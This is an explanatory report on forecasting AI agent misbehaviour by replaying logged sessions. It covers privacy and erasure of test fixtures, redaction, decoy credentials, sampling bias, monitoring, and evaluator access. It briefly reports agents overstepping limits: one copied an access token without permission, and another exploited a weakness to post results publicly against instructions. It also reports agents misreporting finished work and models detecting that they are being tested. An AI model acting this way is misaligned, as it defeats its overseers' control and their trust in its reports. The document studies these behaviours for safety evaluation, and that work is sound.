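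These studies used interviews and online posts, so their rates don't transfer directly to agents' traces. A coding trace could be easier to identify, because an unusual function name or error message may also appear in a public repository, or harder if the work never left the company. If the software that removed identifying details from Williams and colleagues' 1.3 million conversations missed some in just one in 1,000, about 1,300 conversations would still contain them.

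### What an erasure request does to a fixture

Article 17 lets people ask an organisation to erase their data, for example if it no longer needs the data, if they withdraw consent, or if they object and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue. The organisation normally has a month to respond. Suppose the developer who used the build-server agent asks its provider to erase everything about her, and the provider has kept her session as a fixture.

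1. The provider has to find the session. If the fixture still carries her account number, this is easy. If the provider has removed the number and can no longer tell whose session it is, Article 11 generally relieves it of the duty. The duty returns if she supplies enough detail to identify the session, such as the date and the wording of her request.
2. It has to check for exceptions. One applies to scientific research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. Losing one fixture out of thousands would rarely do that, but losing the only record of a serious incident might.
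3. It has to find every copy. Besides the trace and the snapshot, these could include altered versions of the scenario, a tool simulator's database of old responses, and the outputs of each model tested on the fixture, which may quote her files.
4. It has to correct comparisons with earlier results.

OpenAI tells European users that it removes deleted data within 30 days, except for content that they had allowed it to use to improve models and that it has already de-identified and separated from their accounts. This exception would allow a fixture to be kept after the original chat is deleted. Whether the developer still has a right to erasure depends on whether the fixture is truly anonymous, which separating it from her account doesn't guarantee.

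Anthropic says it will not use a deleted chat to train future models, but that the data will remain in models it has already trained and in training runs under way. A fixture is easier to remove because a team can delete it without retraining anything.

Erasing even a few fixtures can change the results substantially. Suppose a model failed 10 of 200 fixtures, a rate of 5%, and the provider erases eight fixtures, four of which the model had failed. A new model that behaves exactly like the old one will now fail 6 of 192, or 3.1%, and look much safer. The team can avoid this mistake by recalculating the old model's score on the same 192 fixtures, provided it has kept a pass or fail result for each one. It doesn't need to keep any of the session's text.

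A request from the colleague whose files appear in the snapshot is harder to handle. She has no account with the provider, and her name may appear only in a comment in her code. The team could replace her work with an invented project of similar size and keep the rest of the fixture. This would change the test, so the team would have to rerun the old model before comparing it with a new one.

### Stored chats in the *New York Times* case

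A court order can also override a company's promises about deletion and access. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT logs as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended in September 2025.

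In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case and proposed to search for the relevant ones instead. In December, Wang refused to change the order, citing the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who could see the material. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

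The conversations went only to the opposing side, under restrictions. Still, a court may demand sessions stored for testing, and the recipients may include people with the skill to search them closely. Stein contrasted ChatGPT users, who had submitted their messages voluntarily, with people whose calls were secretly recorded. That distinction is less reassuring for the third parties in an agent's trace, because they submitted nothing.

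### Scrubbing a trace without breaking the test

Developers can reduce what a stored session reveals in several ways, each with its own cost.

| Technique | What it does | Cost to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Replaces each name or number with a blank or a label | The agent can't tell two customers apart |
| Consistent replacement | Gives each person the same invented name everywhere | Other details may still identify them |
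| Synthetic rewriting | Creates a new session with a similar structure | It may omit the odd detail that caused the failure |
| Automated grading | Lets a model read the sessions and publishes only totals | Outsiders can't inspect the cases behind a rate |

The test incidents that Chawla and Koul built show why it matters how private data is replaced. In one, an attacker's account number replaces the right one in a payout, and the repaired tool checks the account before paying. If a privacy filter replaced both numbers with "ACCOUNT", the fraud would disappear from the test. If it used a new number for every occurrence, even an honest payout would look fraudulent. Using the same substitute each time an account appears, and a different one for each account, keeps the two distinct and lets the check work.

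The replacement also has to be the right type and size. In another of their incidents, a tool mistakes an order number for a refund amount. If a text label replaced the number, the tool would probably stop with an error instead of paying out. A made-up number would preserve the fault, but it would have to exceed the repaired tool's refund limit. An order number of 17 would fall under that limit and leave the repair untested.

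Chawla and Koul designed their privacy filter to keep the structure that their tests check, but they didn't measure how often the filter changes a verdict. Synthesized, a company that sells test data, is developing a product that masks or generates business records while keeping the links between them consistent, according to Help Net Security's *Synthesized builds Test Data Agent to validate AI agents with production-like data*. The announcement gives no results, but the goal is right. An invoice should still match its supplier and purchase order after the names have changed.

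Synthetic rewriting offers more privacy because the original text doesn't have to remain in the test. The UK AI Security Institute used a mild form of this when it turned colleagues' coding sessions into short task descriptions. But the more a rewrite changes the original, the less useful it is for forecasting how often something happens in real use. The rewritten text also needs its own privacy check, because a model may copy a distinctive phrase from the original.

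Williams and colleagues automatically removed identifying details and graded the conversations, then published only overall rates and comparisons. This protects users from human readers, but outsiders can't check how the grader classified a particular conversation. As an alternative, the researchers tested WildChat, whose contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for explicitly agreeing to have their anonymised chats collected and released.

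Williams and colleagues resampled 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using chats shared with explicit consent therefore reduced accuracy, but much of that loss may be due to the age of the chats, which date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers say that public data would have to be tested separately for agents.

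### When redaction removes the hazard

Removing private details from a recorded session can also remove the danger that a safety test has to reproduce. In the incident described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol copied an access token to another machine without permission. If a privacy filter had replaced the token with the word "REDACTED", a replay would give the agent nothing useful to copy, and the agent might pass the test only for that reason.

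A *type-preserving substitute* is an invented key in the right format that no service accepts. A *working decoy* is a key that works, but only on an isolated copy of the service containing invented data. Testers can use the two to observe different parts of the same behaviour.

| What the fixture contains | What the test can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A placeholder | Whether the agent looks for credentials | Whether it would copy or use a real one |
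| A type-preserving substitute | Whether it copies the key or tries to log in | What it would do once logged in |
| A working decoy | The whole sequence, including actions after login | Behaviour that depends on parts of the service missing from the copy |

Suppose that an agent with a real key would log in without permission in 20 of 100 runs and delete something in 5 of those 20. With the placeholder, it would probably never log in or delete anything. With the substitute, testers could see up to 20 login attempts but no deletions, because every login would fail. They could see both the logins and the deletions only with the decoy.

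The failed login, like any error that only the test creates, can lead the model to try a workaround, so a grader should count the first attempt separately from anything that follows. A model may also take placeholders as a sign that it is in a test.

A decoy key needs the same permissions as the original, or the test may introduce a new danger or hide an existing one. The team also has to block the decoy's access to live systems and replace the original key everywhere it appears, including in earlier tool responses and in files that store it in encoded form.

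The same reasoning applies to personal information. Testing whether an agent will post a patient's medical record on a public site requires a record that looks private. If the label "MEDICAL DETAILS REMOVED" replaces the contents, the agent has little reason for caution. A realistic record about an invented patient exposes no one and keeps both the temptation to post it and the harm of doing so recognisable.

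Making these substitutions while recording the session is much easier than repairing a scrubbed trace later. If a filter stores only "REDACTED", the trace no longer shows whether a password was for a test database or the company's payroll. The recorder could store a short description with each substitute, such as "read-only key for the build logs", and discard the original.

If the team may lawfully keep the original text for a short time, it can check the scrubbed version by running the old model several times on both, in an isolated environment with decoys in place of the live keys. If the old model repeats its mistake in 8 of 20 runs with the original and in none of 20 with the scrubbed version, redaction has probably removed something that led to the mistake. The team should then add an invented equivalent before testing a new model.

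## Which sessions are missing from the log, and how much does that distort the result?

Privacy rules and technical limits change what stored sessions contain and keep many sessions out of the test. A forecast based on the remaining sessions can be accurate for those sessions but wrong for other users.

### How a session drops out

If the developer in the disk-space session reached the agent through Codex or the API, her session would not appear in a study of ChatGPT. OpenAI's study would also have excluded a ChatGPT session if she had declined to share her data or had attached a screenshot of the full disk.

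A test that needs a working copy of the machine loses far more sessions. Shi and colleagues kept 129 tasks from 20,000 recorded sessions, and Lu and colleagues ended with 242 from 5,851. The build-server session might fail at this stage too, because its logs and cache aren't part of any code repository.

Williams and colleagues sampled individual user messages rather than whole conversations, so a conversation with 50 messages was 50 times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one. This is the right way to estimate a rate per response, but that rate can make long sessions sound safer than they are. If an agent misbehaves in one in 10,000 responses, and failures are independent, about one in 200 sessions with 50 responses will contain a failure.

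A team that builds tests from incidents can use a session only if someone flagged it. If the developer never notices that the agent deleted the wrong directory, the team has no reason to look at the trace.

Missing sessions distort a rate only if agents behave differently in them. Let f be the share of all sessions that the log contains, and let k be the misbehaviour rate in the missing sessions divided by the rate in the log. Then

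true rate = logged rate × [f + (1 − f)k].

Suppose the log contains 80% of sessions. If the missing 20% contain no misbehaviour, the true rate is 0.8 times the logged rate, so the log overstates it by a quarter. If misbehaviour is ten times as common in the missing sessions as in the logged ones, the true rate is 2.8 times the logged rate. The log can therefore understate misbehaviour by much more than it can overstate it, making a model look safer than it is.

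Comparing the forecast with real use after release doesn't reveal this error if the developer filters both in the same way. Williams and colleagues filtered both this way, and they note that their rates best represent the part of ChatGPT's traffic that remained after filtering. The median error of 1.5 reported earlier therefore doesn't cover the users they excluded.

### What OpenAI's exclusions probably do

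Williams and colleagues list their exclusions but don't estimate the effect of each one, so the directions in this table are guesses based on how people are likely to use each product. "Too low" means lower than the rate across all of OpenAI's users.

| Excluded from the chat study | How these sessions probably differ | Likely effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary chats, and users who don't share data | More private or embarrassing subjects | Too low for self-harm, sexual content and mental health |
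| OpenAI's employees | More deliberate attempts to find the model's limits | Slightly too low for faults that such testing provokes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Mostly office work | Too high for sexual content, too low for false claims of finished work |
| API | Automated products with their own instructions | Too low for faults with tools, unclear for harmful content |
| Codex | Long tasks with many commands | Too low for destructive actions and false reports about tools |
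| Chats with attached files | Questions about documents the model has to read | Too low for invented file contents and for obeying instructions hidden in files |

Leaving out Codex doesn't weaken a forecast meant only for ChatGPT. The missing chats with attachments are a more serious gap because ordinary ChatGPT users upload files, and Williams and colleagues excluded those chats only because their software couldn't process them.

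OpenAI's coding study has the opposite gap, because every session came from an employee. A programmer at an AI company may notice a dangerous command sooner than most users, but may also give the agent harder work and wider permissions. These differences could bias the result in either direction.

### Requests that nobody has made yet

People learn what an agent can't do and stop asking for it. If the old agent on the build server always failed at large jobs, its log would contain requests to clear a cache but none to reorganise the company's storage. People would soon ask a more capable agent to reorganise the storage and give it the access it needed, but replaying prefixes from the old log would not show how it behaved on that job.

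A log may also contain a request but not the situation that a more persistent model would reach while working on it. OpenAI's long-running model, described earlier, posted results publicly although its instructions allowed it to post only to an internal channel. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said that the model spent about an hour finding a weakness that let it do this, and that earlier models had failed at that part of the task and given up. A team could still learn something by replaying an earlier model's session from the opening request. If the replay started after the earlier model had given up, the new model might accept the failure and move on.

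Old requests can reveal some new faults, though. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had GPT-5.1 continue public chats from 2023 and 2024. The model used its browser as a calculator, a fault called calculator hacking, about as often as it did in real use, although the chats were more than a year older than the fault. Old chats were enough because an ordinary question can trigger calculator hacking. To find a fault that appears only when an agent controls a company's cloud account, testers need a log from agents with that access.

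More replays from the same log can't fill this gap. Williams and colleagues say that even methods designed to find rare failures would fall short if old prefixes don't provoke the risks that come with a model's new capabilities. A developer can collect newer requests by releasing the model to a small, monitored group first, but then some real use happens before the forecast.

### Sessions that end before the harm

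Some sessions stop just as they become dangerous. A monitor may pause the agent, a permission rule may block a command, or the user may close the window. The log then shows only an attempt or the steps leading up to one. If the developer stopped the build-server agent while it was listing her colleague's files, the trace doesn't show whether it was about to delete them.

When users can interrupt an agent, counting only the completed harm in its log makes it look safer than it would be without supervision. Suppose the old agent starts a harmful deletion in 20 of 10,000 sessions and users stop 15 of them in time, so the log records 5 completed deletions. A new agent that behaves the same way would complete all 20 in a replay with no user to interrupt it, and would seem four times as dangerous. The logged count is therefore the wrong baseline for such a replay, though it may be the right figure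 for a product that keeps the same supervision.

To make the comparison fair, the team can count attempts for both agents, or run both in the same isolated environment with the same interruptions. It should also keep the blocked sessions as starting points rather than discard them as incomplete, because they contain the situations in which someone thought the agent needed stopping.

Users who have been harmed may also leave. A developer who loses a week's work may never use the agent again, so the log will lack her later sessions, which might have involved the same fragile project. The log increasingly represents people for whom the agent works well.

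### Why a collection of failures can't give a rate

A uniform sample gives every eligible response the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in the log. A collection of known failures does not provide an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. If a new model fails 20 of 200 recorded incidents, its failure rate is 10% on those incidents but could be almost anything across all sessions.

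Such collections are still good for finding faults. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, uses reasoning models to find and diagnose misbehaviour from the way users respond. This can uncover problems that nobody thought to look for, but it depends on a user reacting, and a user who believes an agent's false report that the tests passed may just reply "thanks".

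Evidence from content moderation suggests that complaints are a poor measure of how common a problem is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to banned content. Across its policies, that share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Many users don't report harmful content, and some seek it out.

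The number of flags also rises when monitoring covers more sessions, even if the agents misbehave no more often than before. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses with tools.

### How rare a fault can a uniform sample reveal?

Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour must be for its absence from their sample to be informative. For GPT-5.4, the limit was about 0.0029% of responses, or one in 35,000.

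1. The sample contains about 700,000 responses.
2. The researchers assume that their audit will notice any new behaviour that appears at least ten times.
3. They accept a 5% chance of missing something.
4. They allow for up to ten new kinds of behaviour, so each gets a tenth of that chance, or 0.5%.

They then look for the lowest rate θ at which a behaviour would appear fewer than ten times with a probability of at most 0.5%:

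P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 responses) ≤ 0.005.

When a behaviour is this rare, the number of cases depends almost entirely on the average number expected, 700,000 × θ. An average of ten isn't enough, because the actual count would fall below ten nearly half the time. The average has to be about 20 before the chance of seeing fewer than ten falls to 0.5%. Hence

θ ≈ 20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.0000286, or 0.00286%.

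This limit depends mostly on the assumption that it takes ten cases to detect a behaviour in the audit. Without dividing the 5% among ten possible behaviours, the limit would still be 0.0022%. If one case were enough, a behaviour would need an average of only about 5.3 cases, and the limit would be 0.0008%. If 50 cases were needed, the limit would rise to 0.01%. The only evidence for choosing ten is the calculator-hacking test.

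The limit applies to behaviours that nobody has described yet. A grader with written instructions can count rarer cases of a known category. For example, the grader found about 15 responses in which GPT-5.4 stated that it was being tested, although the rate was only 2.2 per 100,000 responses, which is below the limit.

A rate below the limit can still mean many failures. If a product gave 100 million responses a day, a behaviour at the limit would occur almost 2,900 times daily. The method is also of little use for detecting rare catastrophic failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of one that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

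### Replaying more of the risky sessions

A team can find more failures with the same number of replays by choosing risky prefixes more often and then correcting for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of deployment simulation. The correction weights each failure by one divided by its prefix's chance of selection.

In an invented example, a team has a million prefixes, and a lightweight monitor flags 10,000 of them as risky. The team replays every flagged prefix and a random 5% of the rest.

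| Prefixes | Number | Replayed | Failures found | Weight of each | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 49,500 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 59,500 | 41 | | 60 |

The estimated rate is 60 per million. Dividing the 41 failures by the 59,500 replays would give 689 per million, more than 11 times as high, because the sample over-represents risky prefixes.

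A single failed response accounts for a third of the estimate, which would be 40 without it and 80 with one more like it. A 95% interval for failures among unflagged prefixes runs from about 1 to 111, so the total could plausibly be between 41 and 151. The weighted sample is still more precise than a uniform sample of 59,500, which would contain only three or four failures on average and would be about as precise as a weighted sample less than half its size.

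The team should have a person check that one response before anything else. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 50,000 would, on average, produce one such case among the 49,500 by itself. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for grading errors. If the grader catches a share r of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, then

corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

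If the measured failure rate is 60 per million, the false-alarm rate is 20 per million and the grader catches 80% of real failures, the corrected rate is 50 per million. But the false-alarm rate is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 20 per million, people would have to check about 150,000 harmless responses and find no false alarms. Pinterest prefers to leave its main figure uncorrected and track the grader's errors over time.

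Pinterest uses a finer version of this sampling every day. Its system weights each item by how often people saw it and how risky an existing safety model rates it, instead of dividing content into two groups. In three policy areas, the share of banned items in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high as in a sample weighted by views alone. Even items the safety model scores low have some chance of selection, so a less accurate model should make the estimate more uncertain but not bias it. Pinterest keeps the actual rates of banned content confidential.

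Unflagged failures must have a chance of being selected too. If the team in the example had replayed only the flagged prefixes, it would have reported 40 failures per million with no sign that anything was missing. Weighting also cannot account for sessions that were never in the log.

OpenAI has introduced a method called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) for finding conversations that are useful for evaluating safety. It combines reasoning models with logistic classifiers, which are simple statistical models that estimate probabilities. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The name suggests a loop in which a reasoning model judges some conversations, the classifier looks for similar ones, and the reasoning model judges those next. This should find more examples of a known problem than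 random sampling would. To estimate how common the problem is, a team would also need to know each conversation's chance of being selected and give some chance to conversations unlike any found so far.

### Rare situations and rare responses

A failure can be rare because the situation is rare or because the model seldom fails in it. Suppose a model fails once per million responses. It might fail every time on one prefix in a million, or have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each prefix. Generating more responses from the same prefixes can help reveal the failure in the second case, but not in the first unless the log contains the prefix that triggers it.

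Recent work on rare failures mostly concerns the model's chance of failing on a given prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a harmful response to any single query. Sampling the model directly might take very many tries, so the paper uses importance sampling, the reweighting method described earlier for whole traces. A team could apply such a method to the prefix just before a dangerous command to learn whether a clean result reflected a safe model or too few tries.

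In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a large one. They first estimate the probability that each prompt produces the harmful behaviour, which can be above zero even if the prompt never produces it in ordinary tests. Most of the risk lies in the few prompts with the highest probabilities. They found that the logarithm of these top probabilities follows a power law as the number of prompts grows, so they can fit a curve to a small sample and extend it. In their example, they use 100 failed attempts at breaking a model's safety rules to forecast whether any of 100,000 attempts would succeed.

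The forecast assumes that the 100 prompts and the 100,000 come from the same source. A filtered log breaks this assumption. A curve fitted to chats without attachments describes how risk grows with more chats of that kind, and can't account for an attached document that contains hidden instructions.

Another shortcut is to use a less safe model to estimate how often a safer one fails. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* estimates how often Qwen3-4B, a small open model, complies with harmful requests, using a version altered so that it rarely refuses. Its method, Logit Path Extrapolation, measures compliance at points between the two models, where compliance is common enough to count, and extends the trend to the original. The experiment needed up to 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling. But the trend is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere. For many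 agent failures, a developer would also first have to produce a model that fails often.

### What happened when OpenAI used the wrong population

OpenAI's experiments with WildChat, the public chats described earlier, show how much less accurate a forecast can be when its prefixes come from different users. About two-thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

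Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44 with 100,000 WildChat conversations and 1.75 with recent private ones. Sheahan and Carroll give higher WildChat figures because they also included two older models, o3 and GPT-5. The two analyses can be compared on the categories for deception and similar faults.

| Average error with WildChat | Williams and colleagues, three models | Sheahan and Carroll, five models |
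|---|---|---|
| Grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Grader doesn't see it | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Many of the individual forecasts were much less accurate than these averages. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For a behaviour forecast at 10 per 100,000, that range runs from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. A developer can use such forecasts to separate common faults from rare ones, but not to predict whether a particular fault's rate will double.

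Forecasts were far worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. They report errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories, and these forecasts were also significantly worse on a separate statistical score. The factor of 37 is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6. That average covers only eight categories, including these six, and a multiplicative error can't be smaller than 1, so an ordinary average would be at least 28. A few extreme misses may dominate one figure but not the other. The finding that WildChat is worse for agent-related faults is better supported than the exact factor.

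These results come from ChatGPT, where agent work is much less common than in Codex, so they don't measure how badly WildChat would forecast the behavior of an agent that edits files on a server. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the data's age, short conversations, missing tools and volunteers' choices about what to share, because WildChat differs from current private use in all of these ways.

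WildChat worked better for comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 of its prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to judge the answers. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, the auditing tool described earlier, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. They may agree because both mostly detect common faults, such as invented facts, rather than the dangerous behaviour that Petri is meant to provoke. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models.

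### Public recordings of coding agents

Researchers can also use public recordings of coding agents, which contain the tool calls that WildChat lacks, but these recordings are also selective. SWE-chat includes only sessions that early adopters chose to publish, and *AgentLogs* includes only sessions from public repositories.

*AgentLogs* avoids the bias of asking for volunteers, but a developer who works in public may behave differently from one at a bank. Public projects seldom hold customer records or working passwords in the repository, so an agent has less to leak. Replaying either collection would probably understate failures that involve confidential data. The bias for other failures is harder to guess, because early adopters might give agents more freedom or might be better at catching the agents' mistakes.

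A developer with private coding sessions could build on OpenAI's WildChat experiment to check how much missing sessions distort the result. It could have the same model continue prefixes from both public and private sessions in the same test setting, then compare each forecast with the model's real rates. It could publish the forecast errors without releasing any private session. Sheahan and Carroll call for this kind of validation and for public datasets with longer sessions and more tool use.

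### What outside evaluators can see

Outside researchers who replay public sessions don't have the private rates they need to check the forecast, and they usually can't read the model's full reasoning. In the WildChat experiment, hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements giving closer access to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

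Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. One of the claims they will assess is that models haven't tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. OpenAI says it will give them access to monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, models and training data, among other things. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

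Flagged behaviour alone can't establish that claim, because it doesn't include attempts that every monitor missed. To estimate how many there were, an assessor also needs a random sample of unflagged sessions, like the 1 in 20 in the example above. The assessor could get this estimate without reading the sessions itself if it chose the sample and wrote the grader's instructions, and OpenAI ran the grader and returned only the totals and the number of sessions each filter removed. The assessor would still have to trust OpenAI to run the grader on the right sessions, unless it could inspect some of them.
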